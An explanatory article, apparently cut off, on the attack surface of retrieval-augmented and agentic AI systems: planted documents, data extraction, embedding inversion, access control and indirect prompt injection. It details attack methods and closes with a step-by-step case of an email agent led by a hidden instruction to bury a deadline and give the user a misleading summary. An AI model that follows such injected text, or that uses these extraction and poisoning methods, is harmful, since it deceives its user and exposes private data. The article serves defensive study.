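# How retrieval, agents, federated learning and cryptography change the attack surface of AI systems

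## Planted documents in a retrieval system

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at the training date, is thin in specialist fields and is mixed with fabrications. To compensate, operators use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in a document store and gives them to the model along with the user's question. This creates a new entry point for attackers, because anyone who can add or edit documents in the store can put text into the model's input without altering the model or the question.

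### The pipeline, and who can write to it

An operator first collects sources, such as Wikipedia, news articles, financial filings, a company's internal documents or the live web. Outsiders have the most access at this stage. Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia page, post on a forum or put up a website, and any employee with upload permission can add files to a company's document store.

Software then splits the documents into passages. For one test in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Outsiders do not control the splitting, but the software takes in whatever the files contain. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one toolkit that hides its text in this loading step.

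Next, an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. The operator chooses the encoder, often a public one that an attacker can also download and study.

When a user asks something, an encoder turns the question into an embedding as well, and the system scores every passage against it:

score(Q, T) = sim( f(Q), g(T) )

Here Q is the question, T is a passage, and f and g are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same network). The function sim is usually the dot product of the two lists, or the cosine of the angle between them. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the "top k"; in the experiments below, k is mostly 5 or 10. An outsider who writes a passage can change its score by choosing its words, without controlling the user's question or the ranking method. The formula has no term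 for who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

Finally, the software joins the operator's instructions, the question and the k passages into one prompt, and the model answers from it. At this point the passages, which strangers wrote, cross a trust boundary, the line between parts of a system controlled by people who trust each other to different degrees. They reach the model in the same string as the operator's instructions.

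### How this differs from poisoning the training data

An attacker poisons the document store by adding or editing texts so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. In training-data poisoning, the attacker puts harmful examples into the data a model learns from, and these affect the model's parameters, the numbers it computes with, only once someone trains on that data. Zou and colleagues consider training-data poisoning difficult when a RAG system uses a model or retriever released by a company such as Meta or Google.

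A planted document needs no training run. It can affect answers as soon as the system has indexed it, and deleting it removes its effect from all later answers. But the operator first has to suspect an attack and then find the document, perhaps among millions. RAG systems also make many mistakes without being attacked. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the system answered only 70 to 83 percent of the chosen questions correctly before any attack, so a few planted errors would not stand out.

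### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues designed what they describe as the first attack of its kind on RAG around two conditions that a planted text must meet. It must rank among the top k passages for the question, and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because a text identical to the question would score very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false passage might rank too low to reach the model.

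The researchers built each planted text from two parts. The second part is a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that implies the false answer. The first part matches the question, and in the simplest version it is the question itself. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can tune the wording of the first part to raise the text's retrieval score. In both versions, the attacker can't read the store or query the answering model, but must know the question in advance and choose a false answer for it. In the researchers' example, the question is who heads OpenAI and the false answer is "Tim Cook".

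The main experiment used 100 factual questions from each of three public question sets, with five texts planted per question and five passages retrieved. The Natural Questions store held 2,681,468 clean passages, so the planted texts for any one question amounted to about two in a million. When Google's PaLM 2 was the answering model and the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever, the attack success rate (the share of questions that got the attacker's answer) was 97 percent on Natural Questions, 99 percent on HotpotQA and 91 percent on MS-MARCO. Across eight answering models, the rate on Natural Questions ranged from 88 to 97 percent.

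Their comparison attacks test the two conditions separately. Planting the bare question five times filled all five retrieved places but succeeded only 3 percent of the time. Planting the false passage without the question in front filled about half the places on Natural Questions and succeeded 69 percent of the time. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded 100 percent of the time, so the copied question isn't necessary for every store.

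The 97 percent success rate depends partly on how few passages the system retrieved. Five planted texts competed for five places and took 96 percent of them, so the model saw almost nothing else. When the researchers let the system retrieve more than five passages, clean text came back in and the success rate fell. The result therefore measures how easily planted texts fill a short list of search results more than how a model handles conflicting true and false passages. Two RAG designs that judge the quality of what they retrieve, Self-RAG and CRAG, lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 77 and 78 percent. An agent that searched the store in several steps gave the attacker's answer in 52 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the question set.

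### Fewer texts, and texts that block an answer

One objection to *PoisonedRAG* is that five texts per question is a lot to plant. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only if the system retrieves more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. It proposes a successor, CorruptRAG, that aims to work without such a majority. CorruptRAG's planted claim can also affect answers to related questions that the attacker didn't list.

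In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) put a single planted passage of the PoisonedRAG type among ten retrieved from Google Search. On the RealtimeQA question set, two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, gave the attacker's answer 80 and 76 percent of the time. On Natural Questions, the figures were 37 and 38 percent. Before the attack, these systems had answered more than half of the questions in both sets correctly, so in many cases one false passage displaced a correct answer. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may well weigh conflicting passages better.

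An attacker who only wants to stop a model from answering has an easier task, because the planted text doesn't have to make a false answer convincing. Xu and colleagues list two such attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG, in which the planted text makes the model refuse to answer. These attacks target availability (whether the system works when someone needs it), while PoisonedRAG targets integrity (whether the system does what it should). Operators may find them hard to notice, because they commonly instruct a RAG model to reply "I don't know" when the passages contain nothing relevant, and a refusal caused by an attack can look the same. Researchers have measured these attacks less than those that produce false answers. In the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, refusal mostly appears as one task in a larger poisoning suite.

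Planted text can carry commands to the model as well, a subject for the section on hidden instructions.

### From one question to a whole topic

PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker knows the question. A survey by Xu and colleagues treats as basic the division between attacks on a fixed list of known questions and attacks that try to shift the answers to many future questions about a person, product or claim, whose wording nobody can predict. The second kind is far more useful to the attacker but harder to carry out. The survey names several methods for it. GASLITE tunes texts so that they rank well for unseen questions about a concept. UniC-RAG groups many target questions into clusters and optimises a small set of texts to serve them all. Topic-FlipRAG aims to change the stance that answers take on a disputed subject.

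Deep-research agents are programs that break a user's question into many web searches and write a report with citations. In May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov described a more practical route of attack, using these agents, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They found that running many searches often does not dilute a single bad page. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia made up 17 to 23 percent of the addresses retrieved, and the same pages kept coming up. One YouTube video appeared for 11 different questions that compared products.

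To exploit this, an attacker finds a page that accepts contributions and appears in the search results for many questions on a topic, then posts a short recommendation there in the page's style. The researchers simulated the post rather than publishing one. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine, and whenever the search engine itself returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words praising an invented business or product to the page's snippet.

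With one altered page per topic, the search returned that page in 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the system. The finished report named the invented entity in 22 to 37 percent of all runs. The paper's figure of 38 to 51 percent counts only the runs in which the search returned the altered page. In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words of planted text at the end. That text made up at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, but 18 to 31 percent of reports still named the entity.

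These simulations favour the attacker in some ways and not in others. Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from the agents' own search logs, which a real attacker could only approximate, and they picked topics where forum advice is common. They did not test how long such a post would survive moderation. But they put the text last in a thread, which is about the worst position for it. Results also varied widely by subject. When the agents retrieved the planted page, an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club appeared in 45 to 100 percent of reports, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to write their reports.

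Commercial products remain untested because a test would have meant publishing false text on the live web. Their citations hint at their exposure, though citations are only a lower bound on what a system reads. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited for the same 176 questions, and 0.4 percent (three citations) of those that OpenAI Deep Research cited.

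After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements, a subject where bad advice can injure someone, reported that people were already trying this on their communities. The researchers then adapted 460 questions from such communities and tried to get a nonexistent compound recommended by editing one page at a time. The system retrieved the edited page for 99 questions, and 46 reports recommended the compound, or 10 percent of all the questions.

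### Where the defences stand

Xu and colleagues sorted 135 publications, dated from May 2020 to April 2026, by the earliest pipeline stage at which each attack or defence acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 describe attacks that plant content before retrieval, while four of the 56 defence papers describe defences that act at that stage.

These figures are counts of papers and don't measure risk. They also depend on selection, since the survey's experts kept 132 of 552 eligible works and then added three. The sorting rule further widens the gap between attack and defence papers. A paper on planted text counts as a pre-retrieval attack because the planting comes first, even though the text does its damage when the model reads it. A paper on a defence against that same text counts at a later stage if the defence works on retrieved passages. There are 33 defence papers at those later stages, so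 the 42 attacks face more than four defences. The numbers do suggest that few researchers have worked on keeping bad text out of the store or removing it afterwards.

The survey's other imbalance is more worrying, because thirty-one of the attack papers target a whole range of future questions or unknown records, while only two defence papers protect at that scale. Both guard private data, so the survey counts no defence meant mainly to stop the topic-wide steering that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated.

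An operator can record the provenance of each text, including who wrote it, and use this to decide whether to admit the text or how much weight to give it. Of the proposals in the survey, D-RAG decentralises these records together with access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches a cryptographic record of origin to the path from evidence to answer. Recording provenance suits a company store with known authors, but it helps much less on a forum, where the operator knows the site but not who wrote the post.

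The bluntest version is to drop all user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, which then used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5. Average report quality, graded by another model from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. They still argue that blocking harms the reports, because such grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes and can miss the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, but the drop they measured is tiny, and many operators would probably accept it for medical or financial questions. Blocking by site name still lets through any page that users can write to if its site is not on the list.

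**Filtering.** Early filters looked for odd text, often by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The garbled strings in some older attacks had high perplexity, but language models now write planted texts that read smoothly. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 altered snippets with 300 clean ones and found that the altered snippets had lower perplexity on average. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to remove real people's posts and keep the advertisement.

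Rewording the user's question before the search worked a little better against PoisonedRAG, cutting the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97 to 87 percent. Removing exact duplicates had no effect.

Another approach looks for clusters in the embedding space, since texts planted for the same question tend to be similar, though a single planted document forms no cluster. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines this search with a second check, in which a language model extracts the entities and relations in a document and compares them with a few documents that people have verified. The system removes a text only if both checks flag it. It is this cautious because, as Si and colleagues point out, aggressive filtering discards useful documents when few are poisoned, and majority voting fails when many are.

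**Tracing.** Since deletion repairs the store, it is valuable to know which text caused an answer. RAGForensics does this after the event. Someone first has to doubt an answer, and a language model then checks which retrieved texts were responsible for it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to do it before the model answers. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a retrieved passage, their method TRACE computes

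influence(x) = ‖ ∇ₓ log P(y | passage) ‖

where x is the token's embedding and y a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". Put simply, this is how much a small change in the token would alter the model's readiness to begin an answer. Phrases with high influence in several passages become suspects. The method then repeats the calculation with each suspect in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across passages.

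Against PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question, a sensitive setting caught more than 90 percent of attacks on nearly all of the six models. A strict setting kept false alarms below 10 percent. No single setting achieved both, but a balanced one kept detection above 80 percent with false alarms at about 13 percent. False alarms rose when clean passages agreed with each other, reaching 39 percent on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. Even the sensitive setting needs a phrase to recur in three of the five passages, so it would probably miss a single planted document. The calculation also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model lack.

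### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, limits the effect of any one passage instead of trying to find the planted text. The model answers the question separately from each passage (or small group of passages), and the system combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the one answer it was used for.

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question, and two of them are planted passages that displaced the two lowest-ranked honest ones. The model answers once from each passage, and the most frequent answer wins. The attacker does best by giving both planted votes to the wrong answer with the most honest votes. The right answer is therefore certain to win only if its lead among the eight honest votes is more than two. In general, the lead must exceed the number of planted passages.

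| Honest votes for the right answer | Honest votes for the strongest wrong answer | Honest passages without an answer | Count after two planted votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 to 4 | Right answer wins |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 to 5 | Tie, no guarantee |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 to 5 | Attacker wins |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 to 2 | Right answer wins |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 to 2 | Attacker wins |

The last row is probably the most worrying. Search results often touch on a subject without answering the question, and if only one genuine passage has the answer, two planted passages among the ten outvote it. Grouping the passages gives the model more context for each answer but makes the vote more fragile. If the model reads them in pairs, two planted passages in different pairs spoil two answers out of five instead of two out of ten.

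Free-text answers need a different counting method, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and asks the model to respond using only the frequent keywords. By default, for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least three answers or a fifth of them, whichever is fewer. With ten answers the threshold is two, so two planted passages that agree can get their keyword into the final prompt alongside the correct one. A higher threshold keeps it out but also removes correct keywords that few passages mention.

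The method is attractive because, for some test questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the defence in full. With one planted passage in ten, this guarantee covered 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions, but only 26 to 38 percent of questions with short free-text answers. With five planted in ten, it covered none. Answers to questions outside the guarantee may still stay correct. Actual attacks with one planted passage succeeded at most 15 percent of the time, compared with up to 97 percent against undefended systems. With the defence, answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

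RobustRAG suits questions that a single passage can answer. If a question requires combining facts from two documents, neither passage is enough, and Xiang and colleagues leave this case to future work. RobustRAG is even less suited to the recommendations that Zhang and colleagues studied. Ten honest diners may well name ten different restaurants, and a vote would discard all ten along with the invented one.

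## What a document store can leak

A company's document store often holds private text, and a RAG system exposes that text in two places, the model's answers and the vector database. The answers can repeat passages that the model receives with each question. The vector database holds embeddings of the documents, which amount to a second copy of the store. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can often turn embeddings back into words. Many operators treat them as harmless because they consist only of numbers.

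A user with only chat access can try to make the model repeat stored passages, or to find out whether a particular document is in the store. Someone who steals the vector database or hosts it for the operator can attack the embeddings directly.

### Getting documents out by asking

A question meant to extract stored text usually has two parts. One steers the search towards certain passages, and the other asks the model to reproduce what the search returned. To get a particular record, such as one patient's consultation, the attacker puts known details about that patient in the first part. To get as much of the store as possible, the attacker sends many questions and tries to make each one fetch passages the earlier ones missed. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this works even for an attacker who knows nothing beforehand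 about the model or the documents.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared six such attacks on four stores: patients' conversations with doctors, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles. For each attack, they divided the number of different passages fetched by the total number fetched, counting repeats. If 100 questions bring back ten passages each, a score of 60.9 percent means 609 different passages. Whether that is most of the store depends on the store's size.

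DGEA, the attack with the highest score, reached 60.9 percent. It tunes strings of words so that their embedding lies far from everything already extracted. IKEA, an attack that asks ordinary-looking questions about topics in the store, reached only 24.5 percent. But DGEA did well only when it used the same encoder as the store, while IKEA did about equally well with a different one. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) also describes earlier attacks as typically having low extraction rates. Its own attack estimates which topics the store covers and uses the estimate to write more varied questions.

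An attacker still has to get the model to repeat the retrieved text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more of it than two small open models did, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the GPT models following instructions better. Newer models may refuse such requests more often. Hidden instructions in a document can also make a model send retrieved text to an outsider, which the next section covers.

Qi and colleagues tested four defences: a filter that rejects suspicious questions, an instruction to the model not to reveal raw private text, an instruction to summarise the passages, and a minimum similarity between question and passage. The filter blocked most attacks but missed the IKEA attack, because none of its questions is a request to copy text. The instruction not to reveal private text also failed against IKEA. Summarising reduced copying in every attack, though a summary of a medical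 record can still contain the diagnosis.

The similarity threshold gave the strongest protection but has the clearest drawback. IKEA's questions typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the passages they retrieved. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 reduced the success of nearly all the attacks to close to zero, but recall, the share of relevant passages that the system finds, fell heavily as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. An operator who sets the threshold high enough to stop IKEA will therefore have a system that answers many legitimate questions poorly.

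How the operator stores the text also affects extraction. Cutting documents into fixed-length pieces made extraction least efficient, while converting them into short "entity, relation, entity" statements made it most efficient because the private facts then took up fewer words.

IKEA is hard to stop because each of its questions may be one the system should answer. A defence therefore has to consider what a user has learned over a series of questions. Xu and colleagues list one such defence, SEAL-Tag, which adds up the evidence disclosed across the series.

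### Finding out whether a document is there

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or knows roughly what it says, and wants to learn whether the store contains it. The answer alone can be sensitive. If the store belongs to an addiction clinic, learning that it holds someone's file reveals that the person was a patient.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains the usual method for testing whether a document is in the store. The attacker turns the document into a question, measures how closely the system's answer matches the document, and concludes that the document is present if the match exceeds a set threshold. RAG is useful because it answers better when it has the right document, and the attack exploits that difference.

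Early attacks that tested whether a document was in the store used odd prompts that a filter could catch. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) replaces them with natural questions on the document's topic, and reports that existing detectors miss them. It also reports that in some settings a rival attack finds more of the stored documents when both are held to a low false-alarm rate. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) cuts the number of questions to five and judges the replies by entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another.

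These attacks should work less well when several documents contain the same facts. A good answer about a well-known lawsuit, for example, doesn't prove that the store holds a particular memo about it. The attacks are more worrying for records whose details appear nowhere else, as in most medical and personnel files.

A system could completely hide whether a document is in its store only if having the document didn't improve its answers, which would defeat the purpose of the store. Defences such as Mirabel and Ensemble Privacy Defense, both in the survey by Xu and colleagues, try to suppress the signal that reveals a document's presence. Membership inference also has a legitimate use in S-RAG, which lets people check whether a company has put their personal data into its index.

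### Stored text and memorised text

Language models can also repeat text memorised in training, even without a document store. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, has separate entries for attacks on training data and for data extraction.

An operator can stop a stored passage from leaking by deleting it and its embedding, but can't simply delete memorised text, which is spread through the model's parameters. It can be hard to tell in a test which source the leaked text came from. If a model outputs text from Harry Potter, the text may come from a retrieved passage or from the model's training data, so results on private records are better evidence that the store is leaking.

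According to Xu and colleagues, *The Good and the Bad* found that retrieval creates a new way for data to leak from the document store but can reduce some leaks of memorised training data.

Some defences protect both the training data and the document store. An operator can remove names from text before adding it to either, scan answers for personal data, and limit how many questions a user may ask. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, limits what the parameters reveal about any one training record, but it does not protect a document that the software later pastes into the prompt.

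To protect the store, the operator has to add the noise somewhere else. Xu and colleagues list systems that add it to words, to retrieval or to the generated answer. One of these, DP-SynRAG, replaces the private documents with a synthetic collection and uses its privacy budget once, so later questions don't use any more of it. Xu and colleagues conclude that these privacy controls commonly reduce answer quality, speed or retrieval quality. They also found that studies measure leakage in units that aren't comparable.

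By definition, differential privacy for single records hides what any one record contributes. It therefore suits a question about common side effects in a thousand patient files, but not a doctor's question about what one patient's scan showed, because the doctor needs the detail that the noise is meant to hide.

### Turning embeddings back into text

The method of Morris and colleagues, vec2text, starts from a stolen embedding e and searches for the text whose own embedding is closest to it:

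x̂ = arg maxₓ cos( φ(x), e )

Here φ is the encoder that produced e, and x̂ is the recovered text. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so vec2text makes a guess and improves it. One model, trained on millions of texts paired with their embeddings, writes the first guess. The attacker runs that guess through φ to get its embedding. A second model then takes the guess, its embedding, e, and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a corrected version. The attacker repeats this for up to 50 rounds.

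In one example, the target was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birth date and town, and after four rounds the guess matched the target exactly.

Vec2text recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly when they were embedded with GTR, an open encoder. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9 percent exactly at 32 tokens and 8 percent at about 81 tokens. Morris and colleagues also tested it on clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of the patients' real ones. It recovered 89 percent of the full names but only 26 percent of the notes exactly.

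Text length is the main limit on recovering text from embeddings. The 100-word passages in the PoisonedRAG test are roughly 130 tokens long, and exact recovery is rare even at much shorter lengths. An attacker would still get many of the words. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and confirmed that recovery gets worse as texts get longer. They also recovered a fraction of hard passwords, which have no clear meaning for an embedding to capture.

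The attack also works on newer commercial encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, about a dozen words. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions and 47.4 percent of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization. The rate for health prompts may be higher because they often began with the same phrases. None were real patient records. With the older GTR, the rates were 11.1 and 14.8 percent, far below the 92 percent that Morris and colleagues reached. But Elaasar and Lopes used different texts, ran at most five rounds and kept only one guess per round, so their figures probably understate what a patient attacker could recover.

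All of this assumes that the attacker can query the encoder. Without feedback from it, vec2text recovered 4.2 percent of texts after 50 rounds, compared with 52 percent with feedback. Anyone can pay to use a commercial encoder, so this requirement is hardly an obstacle there. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million training documents at $35 in 2023.

Later methods need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked samples, where earlier methods needed 100,000 or more. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removes the need to train for each encoder. Its method, ZSinvert, uses a language model to propose words and keeps those that bring the embedding closer to the target. It took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor. The recovered text is rougher than vec2text's, but GPT-4 judged that it revealed something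 about the original for more than 80 percent of Enron emails. This is a weak test, since a "yes" may mean only that the recovered text conveys the email's subject.

### When the encoder is secret

Keeping the encoder private gives only partial protection against these attacks. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates embeddings from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one. The attacker needs a large set of embeddings from the unknown encoder and must know what kind of data they represent, such as English text, but doesn't need access to that encoder or matching pairs of embeddings from the two encoders.

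The attack depends on different encoders arranging meanings in similar patterns. The attacker embeds other texts with a public encoder and trains a network to translate between these embeddings and the leaked ones. Training favors translations that look like genuine embeddings, return to the original embeddings when translated back, and preserve the distances between texts. The attacker can then use ordinary inversion tools on the translated embeddings.

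Jha and colleagues trained the network on up to a million texts of 64 tokens for each encoder. On similar texts, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translation in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. On medical records the range was 1 to 100 percent, and the best results came from encoders built on the same underlying model. For one pair, reducing the number of embeddings from the unknown encoder from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 percent, but reducing it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1 percent. A small company's store may therefore hold too few embeddings for this method to work.

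| Method | What the attacker needs besides the embeddings | Text tested | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Queries to the encoder and a model trained for it | 32 tokens | 92% recovered exactly |
| ZSinvert | Queries to the encoder | First 32 tokens of emails | Over 80% reveal some information |
| vec2vec with inversion | A different, public encoder | 50 Enron emails | 80% reveal some information |

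The last result holds only for the best pairs of encoders, and a language model again judged the output. An email about an expense report awaiting approval was reconstructed as a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement. vec2vec recovers topics, names and some details, but its 80 percent figure is not the share of documents recovered.

The easiest defence is to add a little random noise to each embedding. In tests by Morris and colleagues, one noise level lowered retrieval quality by about 2 percent and cut vec2text's word-overlap score to 13 percent of its original value. However, they had trained vec2text on clean embeddings and warned that training it on noisy ones might improve its results. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov report that ZSinvert remains effective with about the same amount of noise.

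Seputis and Langerak prefer quantisation, which stores each number in an embedding with less precision (eight bits in their case). It reduced what vec2text recovered while preserving retrieval quality. However, this result covers only one attack, and an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded embeddings. For now, it seems safer to protect a vector database as well as the documents it represents.

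### One assistant and two employees

The most ordinary leak happens without an attack. A company's file system records who may read each document, but the program that builds the index usually runs under an account that can read everything. If it copies the text without the access rights, anyone who can question the assistant can retrieve any document. If it copies the rights only once, they go out of date, and an employee who changes departments may keep getting answers from the old department's files.

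Suppose a company's assistant retrieves five passages per question. Amira, in human resources, may read all documents about pay. Ben, an engineer, may read only those open to all staff. Both ask when the company will decide on pay rises. In a search of the whole store, restricted passages rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 5th, and open ones rank 4th and 6th to 9th.

| Employee | Filter before the search | Filter after the search |
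|---|---|---|
| Amira | Passages 1 to 5 | Passages 1 to 5 |
| Ben | Passages 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | Passage 4 only |

Amira gets the same answer whether the software filters before or after the search. If it filters after, Ben's answer rests on a single passage, although four more that he is allowed to read ranked just below the cutoff. The software could fetch 50 passages before filtering, but even 50 may not be enough on a topic where nearly everything is restricted. Ben can also conclude from a strangely thin answer that restricted documents on the subject probably exist, which is a form of membership inference.

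Filtering before the search avoids both problems, but the search software then has to check rights as it goes, which can slow it down or make a fast approximate search miss good passages. This method also depends on the index having up-to-date rights. An operator can combine the two methods by filtering on the index's copy of the rights before the search, then checking the few passages the search returns against the live file system. If the company withdraws Ben's access to a file, the second check catches the change at once.

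Giving the model all five passages and telling it what Ben may not see is a much weaker protection, because the restricted text is already in the prompt. Tests by Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary questions can get around such an instruction.

Stores that link documents into a graph need more checks. Ben may be allowed to read a project page but not the customer contract it links to. If the software checks his permissions only for the page where the search began, it can follow the link and show him the contract. Retrieval Pivot, one of the defences that Xu and colleagues list, therefore checks authorisation at every step through the graph. Another, AC-RAG, builds fine-grained access rights into retrieval in general.

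Access rights can't stop Amira, or someone who has stolen her password, from extracting the pay files one question at a time. They also don't help if a thief copies the vector database, because the thief never goes through the assistant. The section on computing on encrypted data explains how searching over encrypted embeddings addresses the second case.

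## Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A planted document can contain a command as well as a false claim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't see this text, but the model reads it and may act on it.

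In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The attacker needs no access to the system itself. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formally distinguishing indirect injection from direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the chat.

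Vassilev and colleagues collect proofs of concept for attacks on availability, integrity and confidentiality. Hidden text can attack availability by telling a model to start a long, pointless task before answering or not to use its search tool. It can attack integrity by making a model misreport a source or send the reader to a fake login page. It can attack confidentiality by telling an email assistant to forward private messages to the attacker. Text hidden in an email could also tell the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the address book, so that the attack spreads like a worm.

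### Jailbreaks, falsehoods and injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a prompt to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, because a third party wrote the instructions and the user may never see them. Operators can ban an account that keeps trying to jailbreak a model, but an injected request comes from the account of someone who did nothing wrong.

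A planted falsehood contains no command. The simulated Reddit posts praising an invented business worked because the models relied on their sources, and a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text could still have repeated the praise. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless list PoisonedRAG under indirect prompt injection, and an attacker can combine falsehoods with commands. The distinction matters because a falsehood mostly affects answers on its own subject, while an attacker can use a command to request anything that the surrounding software lets the model do.

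### One channel for instructions and data

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to generative models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A retrieval system, for example, can label where each part of the single prompt it builds begins, but the labels are just more text. No separate mechanism enforces them, so their effect depends on the model's training.

Many engineers compare this with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A program is vulnerable if it builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types database commands into a surname field, for example, the database may run them. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command.

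David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that language models can be fixed in a similar way. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can tag untrusted text, or train the model to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the data, but in his view these methods impose a distinction on a technology that has none. He concludes that injection may never have a complete fix. He is also wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

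His other worry comes from the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became common only after about a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he expects a similar wave of attacks if they don't design against prompt injection from the start.

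The argument is convincing for the model taken alone, but a fix may still be possible in the software around it. A program can limit which actions are possible whatever the model outputs, and David C himself recommends protections of this type. The argument does mean that a model's own resistance can't be treated as a guarantee. A parameterised query works every time, while a model resists a hidden instruction only with some probability, which testers have to measure.

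### How an agent turns text into action

An agent is software that calls a model in a loop. The model reads the user's request and a list of tools, then chooses an action. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the loop repeats until the model treats the task as finished. Each result can contain text from strangers, which the model reads before choosing its next action. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction can only write something harmful, but an agent can also delete files or send money.

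One of the test scenarios by Dziemian and colleagues involves an assistant that manages a user's email. In practice, the attack would go like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. The software passes this request to the model, along with tools for opening emails and marking them as read.
2. The model chooses to open the inbox. The software fetches the emails with the user's access rights and adds them to the prompt. One of them looks like marketing, but it contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.
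3. The model reads everything and, if the attack works, chooses to mark the deadline email as read.
4. The software sends this command to the mail server. The server checks that the command comes from the user's account, which it does, and carries it out.
5. The model reads the confirmation and writes a tidy summary of the other emails. The user sees nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

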